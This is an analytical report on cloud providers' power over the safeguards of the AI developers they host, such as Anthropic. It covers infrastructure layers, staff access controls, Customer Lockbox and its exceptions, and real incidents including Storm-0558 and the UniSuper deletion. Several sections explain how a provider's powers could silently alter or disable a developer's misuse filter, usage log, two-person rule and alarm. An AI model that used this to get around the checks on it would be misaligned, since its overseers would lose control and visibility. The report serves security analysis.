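# Cloud Providers' Power over the Safeguards of the AI Developers They Host

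## What does a cloud provider control when an AI developer runs on its machines?

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software services that it runs in its own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest, and providers of that size are called hyperscalers. Developers of advanced AI are among their biggest customers. One is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the hyperscalers own both the data centres and the processors on which Anthropic's models run.

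An AI developer's safeguards also run on the cloud provider's machines. A safeguard is any measure the developer uses to limit misuse or theft of its models, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, a log of what users asked for, or a rule about who may copy a model. The most valuable target for theft is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Most safeguards are software and data, so they depend on the machines that host them and on the company that operates those machines. That company can in principle read, change or switch off what it hosts, and governments can press or compel it to do so.

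This dependence will last for years. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, as amended in November 2026 (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The Google contract runs to July 2033 and the Amazon contract to April 2036. Anthropic also plans to build its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), but rented machines will remain a large part of its supply.

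### The layers of a cloud service

A cloud service consists of layers, each relying on those beneath it, and the lowest layer is the building. Microsoft's *Shared Responsibilities for Cloud Computing* (2017) describes physical security as the one duty that falls wholly on the provider. Google Cloud's June 2024 overview of its infrastructure lists biometric checks, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. Google keeps some of its servers in other companies' buildings, where it adds its own cameras and biometric checks to the landlord's.

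The next layer is the chips and their firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and runs its components. Google designs its own server boards and a security chip, Titan, which it uses to recognise genuine Google machines. Each server has an identity that Google can tie to the chip and to the software the server starts. Only machines running software Google has chosen can obtain the credentials they need on its production network. Google can also revoke machine identities centrally. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has an equivalent called the Nitro System, which AWS (2024) describes as a set of purpose-built cards, a security chip and a hypervisor. Nitro underlies every virtual machine that EC2, Amazon's machine-rental service, has launched since the start of 2018.

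A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer, though several may share one physical server. The hypervisor is the software beneath them that keeps them apart and gives each its share of memory and processor time. On basic rented machines, the provider manages the hypervisor and everything below it, and the customer manages everything above. AWS, for example, runs everything from the hypervisor and host operating system down to the building, while the customer runs the guest operating system inside the virtual machine and whatever it installs there.

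The boundary between what the provider and the customer control is not clear-cut, because the customer manages its half with the provider's tools. The control plane is the provider's software that creates machines, grants permissions and applies customers' settings. When a developer starts a thousand machines or closes off a network, it sends requests to this software, which carries them out. At Google, a system called Borg controls the services that run directly on the infrastructure, including the one that runs customers' virtual machines.

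Control over identity and permissions is also split between the customer, which writes the rules about who may do what, and the provider, which runs the service that enforces them. Microsoft's 2017 paper gives the example of multi-factor login. The customer decides whether to require it, and the provider has to make it work. In Google's cloud, a request goes to a central identity service and then through a series of checks on permissions, logging, quotas and billing. The underlying service runs only after the request passes them all. The same series of checks therefore determines both whether a customer's employee has permission and whether the customer's account is in good standing.

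The provider also runs a key service, which holds encryption keys and uses them on request. By default, Google owns and manages the keys that protect stored data. Customers can create their own instead, called customer-managed keys, but these usually sit in the provider's key service too. The provider's software also writes the logs of who did what and when in the provider's own layers of the stack. Google offers customers a log of its staff's access to their content, so a customer checking whether Google's engineers looked at its data is consulting a record that Google made.

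In security engineering, the root of authority is the party whose permission or control all other permissions in a system ultimately depend on. An AI developer has the highest authority within its own cloud account, where it appoints the administrators and writes the rules, but that authority depends on the provider. The provider's systems store the rules, its software enforces them, and it controls the startup of the machines that run that software.

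### Shared responsibility

Cloud providers have a standard way of dividing responsibilities with their customers. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. The division depends on the service. A customer who rents bare virtual machines must patch the operating system and configure the firewall. If the customer uses Amazon's storage service instead, Amazon runs the operating system and platform, and the customer manages its data, permissions and choice of encryption. Microsoft divides responsibilities similarly and always leaves customers responsible for their data, endpoints (the devices that connect), accounts and access management. For AI services that Microsoft itself operates, it also handles model hosting and what it calls platform-level safeguards, while customers are responsible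 for how they apply the AI.

Shared responsibility is a sensible way to make sure that somebody patches each machine. It is a list of duties meant to guard against accidents, outsiders and the customer's own mistakes. Google Cloud says misconfiguration directly causes most cloud breaches, and also lists stolen credentials and persistent, skilled intruders as threats. It considers shared responsibility inadequate and prefers "shared fate", which it describes as an "ongoing partnership". In practice this means ready-made secure configurations, closer advice, and a programme with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz through which customers can seek cyber cover.

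None of the three companies' accounts of the division covers the danger that the provider's own management, by choice or under orders, might use the lower layers against a customer's wishes. They describe the provider as a partner with obligations. The provider can meet those obligations only because it has power over the customer, yet the model never treats that power as something the customer might need protection from.

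Providers do acknowledge, in the documentation of particular products, that customers may want protection from the provider itself, but the general scheme by which customers learn to divide up security concerns still leaves this out. Google treats its individual employees and contractors as a risk, and its overview describes monitoring of administrators, two-person approval for certain sensitive operations, and a check that code has passed review before it reaches production. These measures restrain an engineer who acts alone but do little about an instruction that the company has properly approved, since the approvers would then be doing their jobs. Providers also sell features that ask the customer to agree before staff view its data, such as Microsoft's Customer Lockbox. AWS, in a discussion of confidential computing (hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory while it is processed),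 reports that protection from the cloud operator is the concern it hears most often from customers.

### The powers to read, to alter and to withdraw

A cloud provider can read what a customer keeps on its machines, alter it, or withdraw service, and a measure that blocks one of these powers may leave the others untouched. Reading means seeing or copying the customer's data. It need not disturb anything, and it can't be undone, because nobody can recall a copied file of weights. Altering means changing code, settings or records, so that a system keeps running but no longer does what its owner believes it does. Withdrawing means stopping the service, closing the account or refusing the use of a key. The customer notices this almost at once, and the provider can usually reverse it if it has not deleted the data.

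AWS says its Nitro system has no mechanism for any person or system to log in to the host machines, read a customer's memory or open a customer's encrypted storage volumes. By its account, even staff with the highest privileges can use only a limited set of logged maintenance commands, none of which exposes customer data. Amazon accepts that its engineers therefore cannot examine a rare fault on the live machine and have to reproduce it, with the customer's help, on separate hardware. AWS (2026) adds that the security firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and affirmed the claims.

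That is good evidence about what Amazon's staff can do with the current system, and it would be wrong to say that the provider can read everything on these machines. It is weaker evidence about what Amazon could do as a company, because Amazon designs the cards, the chip and the hypervisor, and the customer relies on Amazon to keep the restriction in place. The restriction also doesn't limit Amazon's ability to withdraw service, since Amazon can stop a machine without seeing its memory.

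### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It is the usual way to keep a cloud provider from reading a developer's data, but how well it works depends on where the data is at the time.

Data at rest is data stored on a disk. Google's storage systems encrypt it by default before writing it, which protects it against threats such as tampered disk firmware. Google also holds the keys by default, so the encryption protects against a thief who steals the disk but not against Google. Data in transit is data moving between machines. Google encrypts the traffic on its customers' virtual networks, and connections from the internet to services behind its front end are also encrypted. Those internet connections end at a Google machine, which decrypts the traffic and passes it inward using Google's own protocol. Encryption in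 transit therefore protects data from eavesdroppers along the route, but the machines at both ends can read it.

Data is hardest to protect while it is in use. Processors normally work on unencrypted data, so a developer who wants to run a model has to load its weights into memory in readable form. Even if the weights are encrypted on disk and in transit, they stay readable in memory for as long as the model serves customers. Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use.

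Encryption offers less protection against the provider's other powers. It can reveal some kinds of tampering with a file, but it does not stop someone from changing the permissions that govern the key. Encryption also makes withdrawing access to data easier, because disabling the key makes the data unusable without touching it. Google often begins deleting data by scheduling the relevant keys for destruction.

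### Ability, permission and interest

A provider that has a power won't necessarily use it. Its technical ability depends on what the machines allow, its legal permission on contracts and laws, and its commercial interest on what it stands to gain or lose. Amazon limits operator access both technically, through Nitro, and legally, through the binding AWS service terms.

People who argue about the risk from cloud providers often have different risks in mind. Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, was concerned with ability. He argued there that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have access to machines that process Claude's weights, since they can more or less walk up to them. A respondent defending Anthropic's policy answered in terms of permission, saying that few people at the partner companies have authorised access to the weights. The respondent also doubted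 that someone who could merely log in to the same machine could easily steal them. Max Hodak looked at motive, arguing that getting caught would hurt Microsoft far more than the weights could be worth, and that executives would risk prison. Habryka agreed that an attempt was unlikely, and estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would think one worth the risk within a year. That figure is one person's guess, but the reasoning behind it is fair, because these companies compete in AI and a rival's best model is worth more to them than to most thieves.

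The contracts mostly give a provider good reason not to misuse its control. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19 percent of the orders AWS had on its books at the end of September 2026. Amazon could lose that business, because Anthropic can cancel if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it. But a customer cannot cheaply leave a provider that has merely become less trustworthy.

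What a provider is allowed to do and what it has an interest in doing can both change quickly, and a government can change either. A lawful order may require what a contract forbids. Under the CLOUD Act, for example, US authorities can demand data that an American provider stores abroad. Such an order relies on technical abilities the provider already has, so a safeguard based on the provider's promises or incentives is weaker than one based on something the provider cannot do.

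### Five safeguards in one account

Suppose an AI developer keeps its model and five safeguards in a single account with one cloud provider. It encrypts the model's weights and stores the key in the provider's key service. A misuse filter screens requests and answers. A usage log records what users do. A two-person rule, set in the account's permissions, requires a second employee to approve any copying of the weights. An alarm monitors the log and alerts the security team to anything unusual. This design is reasonably good against an outside hacker or a dishonest employee, because either would have to get past several different kinds of safeguards.

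The table shows what each safeguard depends on. All five depend on the building and the chips, so the table lists the chips only where they matter most.

| Safeguard | Provider layers it depends on | Powers that chiefly threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Key service; identity and permissions; hypervisor and chips while the model runs | Reading: a copy of the weights escapes all the other safeguards. Withdrawing: without the key, the developer cannot run its own model |
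| Misuse filter | Control plane; hypervisor | Altering: a changed filter may pass what it used to block. Withdrawing: if the filter stops, the model either stops with it or runs unfiltered, depending on the developer's design |
| Usage log | Log service; identity and permissions | Reading: the log reveals what users asked. Altering: an incomplete record misleads whoever relies on it. Withdrawing: recording stops |
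| Two-person rule | Identity and permissions; control plane | Altering: the rule is a setting, and it binds only those who go through the account |
| Alarm | Log service; control plane | Altering or withdrawing: either can leave silence, which looks the same as safety |

Reading threatens two of the five safeguards listed, while altering and withdrawing each threaten four. A developer that worried only about theft of its weights and focused on encryption would leave most of the right-hand column unaddressed. The safeguards also depend on one another. The alarm can detect only what the log contains, so a fault in the log service disables both.

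Engineers call this kind of weakness common-mode failure, in which one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five safeguards has a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same year is one in ten billion. If a single event that disables all five also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening that year, the chance of losing all five rises to roughly one in a thousand, which is ten million times higher. In general, with *n* safeguards that each fail independently with probability *p*, and a shared cause with probability *c*, the chance of total failure is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ. Adding safeguards shrinks the second term but does not change *c*, so a sixth safeguard in the same account would give the developer almost no extra protection against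 its provider.

Providers understand this reasoning when it comes to their own equipment. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* sets out a principle of avoiding single points of failure, across all regions and down to the silicon in its chips. This helps a customer that fears a broken component or a flooded data centre, but it does not help with a decision by Google, because Google runs every region.

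The three powers produce different common-mode failures in the example. If the provider closes the account, all five safeguards stop, but so does the model, so the public is in no immediate danger from an unfiltered system. The developer loses its business for the time being, and its encrypted weights remain on the provider's disks, with their key in the provider's key service. If the provider instead changes the permissions and settings the safeguards depend on, the model can keep answering requests while the filter, the log, the two-person rule and the alarm no longer work, and the developer may have no independent record showing that they have failed.

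## How can a provider's staff reach a customer's systems, and what has gone wrong?

A cloud provider exercises its power over customers through its employees and the software they write and run. Google and Microsoft both treat their own staff as a risk. Microsoft says it designs access on the assumption that everyone is a potential threat to its services and its customers' data. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all use versions of just-in-time access, in which an engineer normally has no access to customer systems and gets narrow, temporary access when a particular task requires it.

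### Just-in-time access

Microsoft starts from what it calls zero standing access. Kumar and Dani (2015), two Microsoft managers, wrote that the company's engineers already had no standing access to Office 365 and needed several levels of internal approval to get access.

Engineers who maintain Microsoft 365, an email and office service, now use separate "service team" accounts. To get one, an engineer must pass a background check, complete training and obtain a manager's approval. Microsoft repeats the check every two years and automatically disables the account if the engineer misses it. The account alone gives very little access, such as reading some system metadata for troubleshooting. A manager must approve a suitable role before the engineer can request more.

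Microsoft engineers request access through an internal system called Lockbox. Customer Lockbox is an optional addition to it. Microsoft says Lockbox grants a request only if the engineer has the right role, the resource falls within the engineer's work, the time requested is under the maximum, there is a legitimate business reason and a manager approves. Nobody may hold roles that together would let them approve their own actions. Lockbox revokes the access when the time runs out.

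For remote desktop sessions, the engineer must also use a purpose-built laptop with disabled USB ports and no email, and connect through a gateway that requires a physical smart card. The gateway disconnects idle sessions after 15 minutes and signs everyone out after 24 hours. Engineers who type commands instead can use only those their approval covers, so an engineer might be able to look up a mailbox but not change it.

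Google Cloud (2025) requires staff who access customer data to appear on an access list, use a trusted device, sign in with a hardware security key and give a reason, such as a ticket number, which Google's tools check against the person's role. Google is less clear about whether a second person must always approve. Its stated principle is that staff can't access customer data without another individual's approval, but its list of conditions requires a colleague's approval only where the tools require it. Elsewhere Google Cloud describes access by one person acting alone as "extremely difficult", not impossible, so a careful customer would allow for that possibility.

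Amazon goes further for some services. AWS says its operators have no technical means of reading customer data on its Nitro machines, in its key management service or in several other products. For other services, it limits each employee to the systems a task requires, issues short-lived credentials and requires more than one person to approve sensitive operations. Support staff who answer tickets have no access to customer data, and customers can disable the roles those staff use.

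All three companies log what their staff do. Amazon gives the most detailed description. It says it has no shared team accounts, so it can trace every action to a named person. Software on each machine sends events to a log system run by a separate security team, and an alarm sounds if that software stops. Microsoft logs requests and actions and monitors connections through its gateways. Such logs list events, but they don't necessarily record the whole session in a form a reviewer could replay.

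### From ticket to engineer

Suppose an AI developer rents machines from Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and a virtual machine that serves its model keeps crashing. Under the process Microsoft describes, one of the developer's employees first tries to fix the fault, then opens a support ticket if that fails. An Azure support engineer takes the ticket and starts with standard tools and the data the service generates about itself, which are enough for most cases. If they aren't enough, the engineer either requests elevated permissions through the just-in-time system or passes the case to the team that runs Azure, where someone else makes the request.

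The system checks which resource the request covers, what level of permission it seeks and how the engineer signed in. Some types of request also need approval from someone inside Microsoft, such as the customer support lead or the manager of the operations team. If the developer has turned on Customer Lockbox, it must then approve any request for direct access to its data. Once the request is approved, the engineer can work for the period stated in it. On Power Platform, Microsoft's system for building business applications, that period is eight hours, according to Microsoft's *Securely access customer data by using Customer Lockbox in Power Platform*. Requests there need internal approval whether or not the customer must also approve them.

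The internal approver in this process is often someone whose job is to get the ticket resolved. They can catch an engineer who asks for far too much access or has no role in the case, but they have little reason to refuse a plausible request.

### What outsiders have audited

Outside auditors have tested the main parts of Microsoft's description. Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview* lists the audits that cover particular controls, including SOC reports, in which independent accountants examine a service company's controls. For Azure, the SOC audits cover how accounts are granted, just-in-time access, the special workstations and multi-factor login. For Microsoft 365, they cover privileged and remote access and the review of just-in-time requests. The listed reports date from 2024.

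AWS says it publishes one kind of SOC report every quarter and two others twice a year, each covering twelve months. NCC Group's review of Nitro was separate from these reports. Google says its products undergo regular independent audits, but its account of staff access does not link individual statements to specific audited controls.

These audits have a known weakness. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, depends on outside assessors. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in August 2025 that the companies under assessment hire and pay them. Microsoft used one firm, Kratos, both to guide it through its first approvals and to carry out the annual assessments that followed. A former Microsoft employee told ProPublica that the government approved what Microsoft paid Kratos to tell it to approve. Kratos denied this and pointed to its accreditation for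 impartiality. Even a rigorous audit tests only the controls on its list, so a provider can pass while another route to customers' data stays open.

### The stolen signing key of 2023

One such route is the identity system, which verifies who each user is. When a user signs in, the provider issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Other services admit anyone who presents a token with a valid signature, so someone who obtains the key can forge tokens in other people's names.

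In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government (Microsoft calls it Storm-0558) began doing this to customers of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and private-sector experts that investigated major incidents for the US government. The Board reports that the group read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

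Two faults made this possible. First, Microsoft had not retired the stolen key, which dated from 2016. It had planned to do so in March 2021, but that year it stopped replacing keys of this type altogether after a manual replacement caused a large outage. It also had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still valid. Second, a software flaw led business email to accept the key, which should have worked only for consumer accounts. Together, these faults meant the key could open essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

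Just-in-time access offered no protection here. The forged tokens made the intruders appear to be the mailboxes' owners, so there was no staff request for Lockbox or a manager to block. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion, which the State Department discovered on 15 June. A rule that the department's analysts had written raised further alerts the next day, but it depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, and by 3 July it had repaired the flaw, replaced other signing keys and improved its monitoring.

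When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer. In September 2023 it told the public that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. Microsoft soon realised that it had not found a dump containing the key, but it corrected the statement only six months later, after repeated questions from the Board. Until then, customers believed that Microsoft understood the leak and had closed it.

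The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The strongest part of its case is the comparison with competitors. Google had rebuilt its identity system so that it could check many tokens against a record of those it had issued. Amazon used narrowly limited signing keys in place of general-purpose tokens, and Oracle gave each customer a separate pair of keys. Microsoft's use of a single key with power over every customer was therefore a design choice, not a requirement of cloud computing. The Board also recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including the providers' own access, and give customers those logs free of charge. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credits Microsoft in the post *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant effort since then, including a company-wide security programme called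 the Secure Future Initiative.

### The actor-token flaw of 2025

The security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found another way to impersonate Microsoft's customers while that programme was under way. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw in Entra ID, the service that holds the accounts and permissions of organisations using Microsoft's cloud. Some Microsoft services used undocumented "actor tokens" to act on a user's behalf when communicating with each other. An older interface to Entra ID did not properly check which customer such a token came from.

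As a result, Mollema could have used a token from his own test environment to impersonate anyone in any other organisation, including its most powerful administrators. Organisations in Microsoft's separate national clouds were probably not exposed. Someone with an administrator's powers could then access the organisation's email and documents and take control of whatever it ran in Azure. If an AI developer kept all its safeguards in one Azure account, an intruder could have changed them while appearing to be the developer's own administrator.

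Customers had little chance of noticing this. Reading the directory of users and settings left no trace in the victim's logs. Changes usually left an entry, but it looked like the work of a legitimate administrator to anyone who didn't know what to look for. No security setting available to customers would have blocked the tokens.

Mollema, who did not work for Microsoft, found the flaw while preparing conference talks and reported it on 14 July 2025. Microsoft fixed it worldwide three days later, added further restrictions in August and published an official vulnerability notice in September. Microsoft found no sign in its internal data that anyone had abused the flaw, but customers had almost no records of their own with which to check this. Practical 365, a publication for Microsoft administrators, noted that the flaw received the rare severity score of 10.0 and had gone undetected throughout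 the Secure Future Initiative.

### Digital escorts

The staff-access process can also fail even when everyone follows it. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive US Defense Department computer systems. The department requires people who handle sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft met the rule by hiring "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances. A foreign engineer described a job, such as updating a firewall, and the escort pasted the engineer's commands into the government's cloud.

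Many escorts lacked the skill to judge what they were pasting. One told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system agreed that an escort would not recognise a harmful script with a harmless-sounding name. The systems held data just below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

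Microsoft said in its defense that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, that escorts received specific training, and that it had described the arrangement to the government. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, argued that audit logs and other safeguards kept the risk minimal. ProPublica later obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted in February 2025. The 125-page plan described escorted access for "non-screened personnel" two-thirds of the way through, but did not mention China or foreign engineers. The Defense Department's IT agency accepted the plan.

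Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for the Pentagon's cloud that July. ProPublica reported that in August the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the engineers had compromised national security. New Pentagon rules in September banned China-based staff and required companies to record maintenance by foreign engineers. A December 2025 law barred people in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the Pentagon's cloud. The Pentagon did not respond when ProPublica asked that month about the audit and the investigation.

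ProPublica documented a serious exposure, but not a theft or an act of sabotage. The case is still a strong example of an approval step that satisfied a rule without providing the intended protection. The engineer lacked the legal authority, and the escort who had it did not reliably have the engineer's knowledge. A manager at any provider who approves an engineer's request without understanding the commands is in much the same position as the escort.

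### The deletion of UniSuper's environment

In May 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, lost a large part of its computer systems because Google's staff had left a field blank a year earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the omission happened in early 2023, when Google operators used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds, a group of machines reserved for a single customer. Because the field was blank, the system applied a default that nobody knew about, a fixed term of one year, and deleted the private cloud when the term ended.

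Google normally warns customers before a deletion they have requested, but UniSuper got no warning because it had not requested the deletion. Its online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. TechSpot dates the full restoration to 15 May, thirteen days after the loss.

The deletion affected only one customer and one service, in a single region, though the private cloud was spread across two zones that are meant to fail separately. Google says UniSuper's backups in Google's separate storage service survived, although early reports suggested they had been lost, and that these backups and another company's backup software helped speed the recovery. Google has since retired the internal tool, checked every other private cloud of this type and corrected the behaviour that led to the deletion. It says no such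 incident had happened in its cloud before.

Google said its operators "followed internal control protocols". Those protocols evidently did not require anyone to check for empty fields, and a second approver who also did not know about the hidden default would probably have approved the same form.

### Theft, error and deliberate abuse

No provider employee is known to have deliberately used their access against a customer in any of these four cases. Storm-0558 stole a credential. Microsoft considered whether an insider was involved, but its investigation found no evidence of one and it judged this unlikely. The actor-token flaw was a design error that an outsider could have exploited, management chose to accept the risk of the escort programme, and the UniSuper deletion was an accident.

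There is little public evidence of deliberate abuse, but this would be true even if abuse happened occasionally, because the provider keeps most of the records that would reveal it and decides what to publish. Google says its security teams investigate suspicious access by staff and refer extreme cases to outside authorities, which leaves less extreme cases inside the company. Concern about abuse is therefore based mainly on what staff are able to do, unlike concern about theft and error, which is based on past incidents.

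The events also show the limits of just-in-time access. It restricts what a human engineer can do with a temporary permission, but it does not govern a signing key that can impersonate the customer, a token that one service uses to act for a user in another, or a setup tool whose mistake takes effect a year later. All of these give the provider power over a customer's systems, and some reach much further than any engineer's session. An AI developer that asks its provider only how many people can log in to its machines will learn about one of the better-guarded routes and miss these others.

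### The case for the providers' security

The providers argue that the realistic alternative, in which customers run their own machines, is worse. A company that does this also has administrators with too much access, forgotten keys and mistyped settings, and usually has fewer people to find these problems. Few firms could afford purpose-built laptops for every administrator, a security team independent of the engineers, and outside audits several times a year. Most are also too small to give access control and access monitoring to separate teams. AWS says it does this and runs the two as independent systems, so that no individual or group can undermine both.

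Central control also speeds up repairs. Microsoft closed the actor-token flaw for all its customers in three days. If thousands of organisations had run their own copies of the software, each would have had to install a patch, and some would have taken months or never done it. The Cyber Safety Review Board did not advise anyone to leave the cloud, and it found that at least one major provider already used each of the identity protections it recommended.

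This argument is persuasive for an ordinary business but weaker for a leading AI developer, which can afford a strong security team and whose model weights would attract the most capable attackers. The argument also concerns how often failures happen more than how far each one spreads. In 2023, the group with Microsoft's key could choose among Microsoft's customers worldwide, whereas an intruder who broke into a company's own mail server would have had only that company's mail.

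The customer's own precautions mattered a good deal in two of the cases. Google deleted UniSuper's environment, but UniSuper had backups outside it. The State Department's analysts followed up an alert that the department had written itself, although the log they relied on came from Microsoft. Commerce Department officials, who lacked the premium licence, learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week after the State Department raised the alarm. They then asked for the earlier logs and found that Microsoft had never collected some of them.

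## What does Customer Lockbox let a customer refuse?

Customer Lockbox lets a customer refuse a Microsoft engineer's request for temporary access to the customer's data. Microsoft offers versions for Azure, Microsoft 365 and Power Platform, and Google has a similar feature called Access Approval. Amazon says its staff have no access to customer data on its Nitro machines, which would leave customers with no requests to approve or refuse.

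These arrangements work reasonably well for routine support. The exceptions matter more to a developer that fears pressure on the provider, because that pressure is likely to come through them.

### The Azure process

Lockbox does nothing until a Global Administrator, the most powerful kind of account in a customer's organisation, turns it on. Microsoft also requires the customer to have an Azure support plan. According to *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* (Miller, 2026), Lockbox costs nothing beyond that plan, but customers who buy Azure support from another company may be unable to use it. Customers have to enable Lockbox for the whole organisation, not for a single subscription (a unit Azure customers use to divide their resources and bills).

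A Microsoft engineer's request for access can begin with a customer's support ticket or with a problem Microsoft finds itself. After the request passes Microsoft's own just-in-time checks, Lockbox sends it to the customer for approval only if the engineer needs direct access to the customer's data.

Who can approve or deny a request depends on what the engineer wants to access. For resources within a subscription, the subscription's Owner can decide, as can someone with the narrower role of Azure Customer Lockbox Approver for Subscription. Only a Global Administrator can decide on requests to access the organisation's central directory of accounts and settings. Microsoft emails the approvers a link to the Azure portal, where they can read the request and the related support ticket before deciding.

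A denial ends the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access, which is the right default for a security control.

Many organisations give their administrators powerful roles only for short periods. Lockbox recognises only the roles that people held when it began to process a request, so an administrator who activates the Owner role after the notification email arrives cannot approve the request. The customer has to activate such roles in advance or give somebody the narrower approver role permanently.

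Azure logs the creation of each request and the customer's decision. Requests about a subscription go into that subscription's activity log, which also shows when requests expire, and requests about the central directory go into a separate audit log. None of the log entries Microsoft lists describes what the engineer did after getting access.

### Which services it covers

Microsoft lists about forty Azure services that support Lockbox, including virtual machines, storage, databases, the Kubernetes service that many companies use to run their software, and Log Analytics, which stores logs. Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for managing encryption keys, is not on the list. A customer therefore cannot count on Lockbox to control access to the service its encryption depends on, though this doesn't mean engineers can read the keys. Miller recommends setting up good key management before Lockbox,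 and finding out which systems Lockbox does not cover.

The list does include Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its own customers. However, Microsoft also monitors the service for abuse. If its automated tools flag a customer's content or a suspicious pattern of use, authorised employees may read the prompts and answers concerned. Their team managers approve the access, and Microsoft's description of the process has no step at which the customer agrees.

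This makes sense because a customer suspected of misusing a model should not be able to veto the investigation. Some customers can get approval for a modified arrangement without human review, but automated review may continue, and Microsoft may restrict their accounts if it finds signs of serious abuse. Still, Microsoft staff may read a customer's prompts without asking, which a company could easily fail to realize when it sees Azure OpenAI on the Lockbox list.

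### The versions for Microsoft 365 and Power Platform

The Microsoft 365 version covers email, documents, Teams chats and conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and its deadlines are much shorter than the Azure version's. Microsoft includes it in its more expensive subscriptions and in add-ons to others. The Azure notification emails contain a sign-in link, but Microsoft leaves such links out of the Microsoft 365 emails, presumably because attackers often imitate emails of this kind.

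This version also keeps a better record. The customer's audit log names each action the engineer took after approval, gives its time and network address, and attributes it to "Microsoft Operator". The log leaves the field for the affected item empty.

On Power Platform, a customer cannot revoke an approval during the eight hours of access. Lockbox does not cover Power Platform features that rely on Azure OpenAI unless a feature's documentation states otherwise.

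The table compares the three versions with Google's feature.

| | Azure | Microsoft 365 | Power Platform | Google Access Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered request lapses after | 4 days | 12 hours | 4 days | 14 days, or earlier if the request expires sooner |
| Length of access | As stated in the request | At most 4 hours | 8 hours | Until a date and time the customer chooses |
| Who approves | Subscription Owner, Lockbox approver or Global Administrator | Global Administrator or Lockbox approver | Power Platform administrator | Anyone to whom the customer gives the approver role |

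### When Microsoft does not ask

Microsoft documents three situations in which its staff may see a customer's data on Azure without a Lockbox request: emergencies, incidental exposure and external legal demands.

The emergency exception applies when an event outside standard operating procedures requires urgent action to restore access to a service, to prevent the corruption or loss of customer data, or "to investigate a security or abuse incident". An earlier copy of the documentation does not include the words about security and abuse, so Microsoft appears to have widened the exception. Microsoft calls these emergencies "break glass" events and says they are rare and mostly do not require access to customer data.

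Restoring a service is a fairly narrow purpose, and a customer can usually tell whether its service is down. An investigation is much harder for the customer to judge, because Microsoft decides whether there has been an incident, how urgent it is and whose data matters, and the customer may itself be under suspicion. Suppose officials informally tell Microsoft that hackers are using a developer's model, and ask it to look at the developer's usage log. Because they have made no legal demand, Microsoft's engineers would, on a strict reading, still need the developer's approval, unless Microsoft declared an abuse incident and treated it as urgent. Under that exception, Microsoft does not promise to tell the customer afterwards.

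Incidental exposure happens when an engineer working on the underlying platform comes across customer data by accident. In Microsoft's example, a network team records traffic to diagnose a fault and captures some of a customer's data with it. Microsoft says this rarely exposes meaningful amounts of data and suggests customer-managed keys as further protection. This exception matters less than the others to an AI developer worried about its weights, because an accidental capture is unlikely to contain so large a file. But it could contain something as short as a password or access token, and only Microsoft knows whether an exposure was really accidental.

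External legal demands do not trigger a request on any version of Lockbox. In its FAQ for the Microsoft 365 version, Microsoft answers "No" to the question of whether the feature protects against requests from law enforcement or other third parties. It adds that when it receives a subpoena, it always tries to redirect the sender to the customer. Lockbox gives the customer no chance to refuse a lawful government demand and creates no record that Microsoft complied.

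Customer Lockbox is useful despite these gaps if a developer is worried about careless support staff, but the legal exception removes the protection a developer would want against governments.

### Google's version

Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval* describes separate features for logging and approving staff access. Access Transparency logs what Google's staff do when they access a customer's data. Access Approval, which a customer can enable only after enabling Access Transparency, requires the customer's consent for that access.

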